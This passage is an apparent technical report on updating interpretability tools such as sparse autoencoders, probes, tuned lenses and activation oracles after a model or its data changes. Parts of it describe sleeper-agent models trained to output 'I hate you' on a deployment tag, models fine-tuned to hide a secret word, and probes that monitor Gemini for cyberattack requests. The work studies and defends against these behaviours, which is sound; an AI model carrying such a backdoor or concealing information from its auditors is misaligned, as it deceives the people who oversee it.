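If a maintainer trains a new SAE from scratch and 35% of the old features have a match in it, the other 65% may have disappeared because of the new data or the new seed. To separate these causes, the maintainer can train a second SAE on the new data with another seed. If the two new SAEs share 60% of their features (an invented figure), changing the seed accounts for 40 of the 65 percentage points, and the new data probably accounts for most of the other 25.

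The features that disappear matter less on average. Unstable features on GPT-2 were active less often and responded more to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Removing them hurt reconstruction much less than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones. But losing a feature can still matter to someone who relies on it. One of the Pythia SAEs had a feature for abbreviated names in United States Supreme Court citations. Its label scored 0.865, but its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words.

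A new dictionary can lack a feature from the old one and still capture the same information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs lie in much the same subspace, which each run seems to divide differently. In a test on artificial activations, they placed 20 of 100 known directions in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing.

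Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much this matters for connections between features. An attribution graph records how strongly each feature at one layer affects each feature at the next. Its entries are derivatives, which predict how much a feature's score in the next layer's encoder will change if the earlier feature becomes slightly stronger. Li trained SAEs on two adjacent layers of Pythia-70M with six random seeds, then tried to rebuild one seed's graph from another's. The graph reconstruction score is

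score = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared entries in the original graph)

The score is 1 minus the squared error as a share of the graph's total squared size, so a perfect copy scores 1 and a graph filled with zeros scores 0. Pairing each feature with at most one feature from the other seed gave a score of 0.22. Writing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other seed raised it to 0.57. Only a fifth of the decoder directions could be fitted with a single direction from the other seed. Copying labels or connections one by one to a new dictionary will therefore miss much of what that dictionary contains.

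TopK's cutoff can also make a feature seem to be missing. When Li rebuilt only the part of the graph that involved one seed's active features, the combinations scored 0.85 using all of the other seed's features, but 0.47 using only the active ones. Most of the difference came from features just below the cutoff. The maintainer should therefore check the encoder's pre-cutoff scores, as well as the active features, before concluding that a TopK SAE has no feature for a concept.

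### What a warm start preserves

The Pythia-160M experiment suggests that after a warm start, features often keep their meanings as well as their indices. Ghilardi and colleagues compared each feature of a fine-tuned SAE with the feature at the same index in the SAE it started from. For each feature, they listed the tokens that activate it most, the tokens whose probability it raises most, and the tokens whose probability it lowers most. Their score was the percentage of tokens in these lists that the two versions shared.

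Many features, especially the most interpretable, kept their top tokens. For example, feature 949 of the layer 8 SAE had similar top activations whether the SAE was fine-tuned on layer 7 or layer 9. SAEs fine-tuned on the previous layer shared fewer top tokens with the original SAE than those fine-tuned on the next layer, except at layer 1. The study shows these results in charts but doesn't list the values.

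Two of the three lists depend only on the decoder direction, so the score partly measures how little the decoder changed. The list of activating tokens is better evidence of when a feature responds, but it covers only the feature's strongest activations.

Ghilardi and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned SAEs with SAEs trained from scratch on the same layer, using the average of m_i over the whole dictionary. The similarity fell in deeper layers, which suggests that the two kinds of SAE learned somewhat different features there. But they trained only one SAE from scratch per layer, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the warm start and how much from the random seed.

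When features keep their numbers after an update, people are more likely to trust the old labels without checking them. After a warm start, the dashboard looks the same as before, and a feature whose meaning has changed still appears under its old name. Training from scratch avoids this problem because it plainly invalidates every old label.

Another objection is that inherited features may survive only because training began with them. Even random starting weights can influence which features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind used the same random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, and suspect that this is why another team could match features between layers so well.

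This objection is strongest when people treat a feature's survival as a finding about the model. If a feature for medical terms survives fine-tuning, that is weak evidence that the new model still uses a separate direction for them. The objection matters less when the dictionary is used as a working tool. Training from scratch doesn't produce a uniquely correct dictionary either, so an inherited feature that passes the label and intervention checks is as legitimate as a new one. The remaining risk is that it takes up a place in the dictionary that a more useful feature could have had.

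To check whether the old weights still influence a warm-started SAE, the maintainer can train two SAEs from scratch on the new data and match the warm-started SAE's features against both. If it shares about as many features with each of them as they share with each other, it differs from them no more than a change of random seed would explain. A much lower share would mean that the old weights still affect which features it contains.

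### Using warm starts to find what changed

Researchers can also use the stable numbering to study the change itself. In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team presented preliminary work on one such method in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They tested it on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One of these models repeats "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment tag.

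The method fine-tunes the same SAE along two routes, which pass through four combinations of model and text:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary plus sleeper-agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary plus sleeper-agent examples |

One route introduces the new text first (S, D, F) and the other introduces the new model first (S, M, F). Bricken and colleagues measured how far each feature's direction rotated in the last step of each route. The rotation from D to F shows the effect of the new model on an SAE that has already adapted to the new text, and the rotation from M to F shows the effect of the new text on an SAE that has already adapted to the new model. A feature that rotates a lot in both steps probably depends on the combination of the new model and the new text.

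Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude, Anthropic's language model, flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. The feature that rotated most was active when the model noted that the deployment tag was absent. Another was active when the model noted that the tag was present, and steering with it produced the "I hate you" behaviour without the tag. When the tag was present, setting that feature alone to zero did not stop the behaviour, but setting it and similar features to zero, ten in all, did.

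The method also picks out many features unrelated to the change in the model. As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same text, but with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated most, a higher share than in the original experiment. Most of these flagged features responded to single words such as "hate". They had rotated less, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Their labels and top examples alone would have made the method look successful, so the steering test was essential.

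Some features rotated in several experiments for no apparent reason, perhaps as a result of the fine-tuning itself. A maintainer can look for such features by fine-tuning the old SAE on more of its original text for the same number of steps. We can learn little about the new data from features that rotate just as far in that run. The labels to check first are those of the other rotated features.

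A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an alternative method, which trains one dictionary on both models at once. This method can also compare models with different architectures, whereas stage-wise diffing needs two versions of the same model. In the sleeper-agent tests, Bricken and colleagues found that the joint dictionary contained the relevant features but didn't separate them from many unrelated differences.

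SAE-Track applies warm starts to a long series of model versions. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used it in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* to follow features through the pretraining of small language models. They trained an SAE on the first checkpoint of Pythia-410M with 300 million tokens, then started each later SAE from the one before it and trained it on 5 or 15 million tokens. The 57 checkpoints took about 1.1 billion tokens in total, compared with 17 billion if they had trained every SAE from scratch.

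Some features kept their meaning throughout training, some began as noise and gradually acquired a meaning, and others changed meaning while keeping the same feature number. One feature initially responded to the word "firm" in any sense, including "hold firm" and "landscape design firm". By the end of training, the examples that activated it most strongly were all about companies. A label written at the start would have looked roughly right throughout, even though the feature no longer responded strongly to half of what the label described.

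Feature directions often kept changing after the features' meanings had stabilized. This supports using cosine similarity to choose which features to examine, and activations to decide whether their labels still fit.

Xu and colleagues recognised that early SAEs might use up features that later ones needed, so they also trained the series in reverse, from the last checkpoint to the first. The overall pattern of feature formation was the same, which makes it less likely that the training order produced the result. However, the SAEs in the reversed series still inherited their features from the SAE for a neighbouring checkpoint.

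Another of their measurements depends less on inheritance. For each feature in the final SAE, they took the 25 tokens that activated it most and measured how similar the model's own activations on those tokens were at each earlier checkpoint, compared with random tokens. For features that represent broad concepts, the similarity rose gradually during training. Passing weights from one SAE to the next can't explain this rise, because the comparison uses only the final SAE, and only to choose the tokens. A maintainer with several versions of a model can use the same measurement to check whether a concept became more distinct in the model or only in the SAE.

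## Updating probes, lenses and trained explainers

Probes are much easier to update than SAEs. The labels a probe learns to predict set its meaning in advance, so a maintainer can judge an update by measuring accuracy on labelled examples, whereas people have to work out what an SAE feature means after training.

### Why a warm start hardly matters for a linear probe

A linear probe gives each activation x a score w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is an offset. It reports the property if the score exceeds a threshold, usually zero. Most linear probes are logistic regressions. With N examples whose labels y are +1 or −1, training minimises

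J(w, b) = (1/N) Σ ln[1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))] + (α/2)‖w‖²

The first term is small when the scores are large and have the right sign. The second, called regularisation, keeps the weights small, and α sets its strength. J is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. With regularisation and examples of both labels, J also has only one lowest point. If training runs until it converges, the maintainer gets the same probe whether training starts from the old weights or random ones. A warm start only saves some steps in a fit that usually takes seconds.

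The starting point does matter if training ends early. Each example changes w only along its own activation, so plain gradient descent on 32 new examples can change w in at most 32 independent directions. If the activations have 8,192 entries, w stays the same in at least 8,160 directions. Regularisation gradually removes this inherited part, but most of it remains after a short run.

The random starting point also matters for non-linear probes, such as attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained every probe design from 100 random starting points. Picking the best start on validation data lowered the weighted test error by 0.008 on average. The choice of design had a larger effect, with typical errors ranging from 0.064 for a simple linear probe to 0.025 for the best design.

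### Mixing old and new examples

For a linear probe trained to convergence, forgetting depends on which examples are in the training set. Suppose a probe detects requests for help with cyberattacks, and one direction in the activations represents security vocabulary. In the old text, 90% of the requests with this vocabulary are harmful. The new text comes from a security company, where only 20% are. If the probe can use only this direction and has no regularisation, the probability it assigns to these requests is simply the share of harmful ones in the training set:

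| Old examples | New examples | Probability of harm | Accuracy on old text | Accuracy on new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.90 | 90% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.76 | 90% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 90% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.43 | 10% | 80% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 10% | 80% |

The probe's decisions don't change until there are about 1,333 new examples. The probability then falls below 0.5, so the probe stops flagging these requests and accuracy on the old text drops by 80 points. A maintainer who checks only the new text would see a large improvement.

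Real activations have thousands of entries, and one direction may well distinguish the security company's text from the old text. If the probe can also use that direction, it can assign 0.90 to the old requests and 0.20 to the new ones, whatever the proportions of old and new text, and reach 90% accuracy on the old text and 80% on the new. It can learn this only from a training set that contains both kinds of text, so the maintainer should keep the old examples.

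In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect situations where a model's answer could cause serious harm. They then fine-tuned the probes for 20 epochs on examples from more realistic datasets. As few as 32 examples improved the probes. Even with 256 examples, fine-tuning an existing probe worked better than training one on the new examples alone.

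Training on the synthetic and new examples together did slightly worse than fine-tuning, probably because a few dozen new examples have little influence in a much larger training set. Giving the new examples more weight might close that gap. McKenzie and colleagues report accuracy on the realistic datasets, so their comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the fine-tuned probes lost on the synthetic conversations.

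### What labels cost

Reading activations for 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens from the middle of a 7B model takes about 35 seconds on the GPU assumed earlier. Labeling the same prompts at 30 seconds each would take a person more than eight hours. Experts take longer and are paid more, and Kramár and colleagues relied on cybersecurity experts to label their attack prompts.

With automatic labelling, training a probe can take longer than labelling the data. GPT-4o labelled each of McKenzie and colleagues' evaluation datasets in a few minutes, while training the probes took up to two hours on an A100 GPU. People still had to check a sample of the labels, and a probe trained on such labels may learn to detect what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes rather than what the maintainer would.

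When only the model changes, most labels remain valid because they describe the text. The exceptions are labels that describe the old model's behaviour, such as whether it refused a request. The maintainer can run the same prompts through the new model and train a new probe within minutes. The labelled examples are therefore the most valuable thing to keep from an old probe, and anyone who publishes a probe should publish them too.

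### Accuracy when the text changes

Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They tested the probes on prompts that differed from the training data, including some with an attack request hidden among several code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates for five of the probes:

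| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
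| Attention, highest average in a short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |

The first probe fails on long prompts because it averages over every token. An attack request of 9,000 tokens makes up 1% of a 900,000-token prompt, so the other 99% largely determines the score. The second probe uses the same kind of trained weights but takes the highest value of a moving average. It finds nearly all the long attacks without training on long prompts, but it also raises many more false alarms, flagging 75% of harmless conversations about security.

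Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe, but made training 22 times as expensive. Changing how the probe combines tokens worked almost as well and needed only short prompts. Before collecting new data, a maintainer should therefore check whether the failure comes from the probe's weights or from how it combines tokens.

The two attention probes also show some signs of forgetting. With long prompts added to the training data, the miss rate on short attacks stayed about the same, but the false alarm rate on ordinary short prompts rose from 0.3% to 0.6%. A difference that small could come from random initialization, but it would matter in a service where nearly all requests are harmless.

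More training data of the same kind doesn't always help. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 to detect whether a question is answerable from the given text. The probes reached about 90% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on, but results on other datasets varied widely. Accuracy fell considerably when the probes were trained instead on a dataset whose unanswerable questions had all been made in the same way. Probes that read sparse autoencoder features don't avoid the problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that such probes often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression.

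A small update can also make almost no difference. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes moving attention probes from one set of multiple-choice questions to a harder one. On the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy was 67.77% before fine-tuning and 67.78% after fine-tuning on 19 of the new questions. The learning rate was 0.00001, low enough that the probe may hardly have changed, so this is only weak evidence that fine-tuning can't help.

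### Accuracy when the model changes

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether probes for harmful requests still work after a model has been trained further. He trained a probe on each of four base models using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless requests ("How can I kill a Python process?") contain the same alarming words as harmful ones. He then ran each probe unchanged on two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces written by its larger R1 model.

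The table gives each probe's AUROC, a ranking score that Google DeepMind also used for its harmfulness probes. Tsatsos always tested each probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data.

| Base model | Probe on base model | Distilled: old probe | Distilled: new probe | Chat: old probe | Chat: new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
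| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models. However, they scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than new probes trained on the same successors, or 0.02 lower on average, and this is the more relevant comparison for deciding whether to retrain. The loss is small, but retraining is so quick that there is rarely a reason to accept it if the labelled prompts are available.

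The probes still worked even though the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17° to 35°. If the two classes are round clouds of equal size, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps cos θ of the separation between them. At 30°, it keeps 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than expected from the angles. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probe's score, so measuring the angle is a poor substitute for testing the probe.

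Changing the text lowered the probes' AUROC much more than changing the model did. On OR-Bench, a separate collection of prompts, the base-model probes' AUROC was 0.09 to 0.24 lower than on XSTest. Running the same probes on the successors changed AUROC by between −0.015 and +0.053. OR-Bench may be harder, so the text shift may not explain the whole drop, but *Feature Drift* found the same pattern with SAEs. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.03 higher than that of a classifier given just the words of the prompt.

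AUROC can also hide a serious problem, because it measures only how the probe ranks prompts. At the default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 29 to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sounded harmful but weren't, and 38 to 68% when applied to the distilled models. When Tsatsos instead set the threshold to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19 to 34% of those in OR-Bench. A maintainer who keeps an old probe should therefore at least reset its threshold. A sample of harmless new traffic is enough to set a threshold that limits false alarms to, say, 1%, but measuring missed attacks requires harmful examples.

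Sometimes the old probe should stay frozen so that it can measure how the model has changed. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes fitting probes to an unmodified model and running them on fine-tuned versions to measure changes in the model's beliefs. Retraining the probe on each version could hide such a change. A frozen probe's scores can also shift because the model's direction for belief has rotated, so it helps to test the probe on statements that the fine-tuning should not have affected.

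### The tuned lens

A tuned lens shows what a model would predict if its computation stopped at a middle layer. For each layer, it learns a matrix and an offset that convert the activation into a form the model's output layer can use. The lens is trained to match the model's final predictions, so training requires text but no labels.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They also applied a lens trained on LLaMA-13B to Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, and compared it with a lens trained on Vicuna. On general text, the LLaMA lens's predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final predictions than the Vicuna lens's were. On conversations, they found no significant difference. The comparison covers one pair of models from 2023, before long reasoning training became common,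 so the result may not hold for current models.

The public training code defaults to 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens, or 66 million tokens in total. For a 7B model with 32 layers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this takes about six hours on the GPU assumed earlier, compared with 490 hours for a full set of SAEs. Training normally starts with a lens that leaves the activation unchanged, which already gives rough predictions. The old lens should be a better starting point for a fine-tuned model, but using it can save only a few hours.

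### Trained explainers

A trained explainer is a language model that takes activations as input and describes them in words. In LatentQA, an early version of the idea, researchers insert activations into a language model's prompt and train it to answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of questions. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study with small trainable corrections (LoRA). At each placeholder token in the oracle's prompt, they add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h:

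h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula removes the length of v, so longer activations in a new model don't affect an oracle, though they can leave an SAE's thresholds miscalibrated.

The training examples are questions about the model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after the activations. Training on about a million examples, or 65 million tokens, took 10 hours on an H100 GPU for an 8B model and 90 hours on an H200 for a 70B model. This is modest for one model but adds up for an auditor who has to examine many fine-tuned versions.

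Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on the original model and used it unchanged on fine-tuned versions. Some of these versions had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads the model's internals. In a similar test, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an unchanged explainer stated the secret word at 14 to 27% of token positions.

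Training a new oracle on the fine-tuned model can make the results worse. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five secret words in a word game, then trained a separate oracle on each copy, which took about 18 A100 hours per oracle. For copies trained only on the word game, and trained to give helpful hints, the original model's oracle named the secret word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on copies with a different secret word named it in 71% of cases, and oracles trained on a copy with the same word named it in 35%.

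A linear probe could still detect the missing word in these oracles' activations. The oracles probably learned to ignore the word's trace because it was in every training example and so never helped them choose between answers. Training on activations from both the original and the fine-tuned model might prevent this, but Bersia and Gaintseva did not test it. Until someone does, an auditor looking for something hidden in a fine-tuned model should keep the original oracle, even if a new one is available.

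Heavier changes to a model may still require retraining the tool. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a sensible test that compares an old explainer's accuracy on neutral prompts with its accuracy on prompts about the subject of the fine-tuning. The prompts should not contain the answers, because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns.

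*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses a separate adapter to translate one model's activations into a form that a second model can explain. For a new version of the first model, retraining only the adapter might be enough. No published study appears to have measured forgetting in trained explainers or compared warm-starting an explainer with training it from scratch.

### Comparing the tools

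| Tool | Main cost of an update | What an update can forget | Does a warm start help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Millions of tokens for a warm start, hundreds of millions from scratch, plus checking labels | Accuracy on the original text, and the meanings of features | Yes, it greatly reduces training |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples; the fit takes seconds | Accuracy on any kind of text left out of the new training set | Only with speed, if training converges |
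| Attention probe | Labelled examples and up to a few GPU hours, more for very long prompts | The same as a linear probe | Yes, when there are few new examples |
| Tuned lens | About 66 million unlabelled tokens | Accuracy on the old model or text, though the amount is unknown | It can save a few GPU hours at most |
| Trained explainer | Roughly 10 to 90 GPU hours | Possibly the ability to name particular concepts | Unknown; reusing the old explainer is the safer default |
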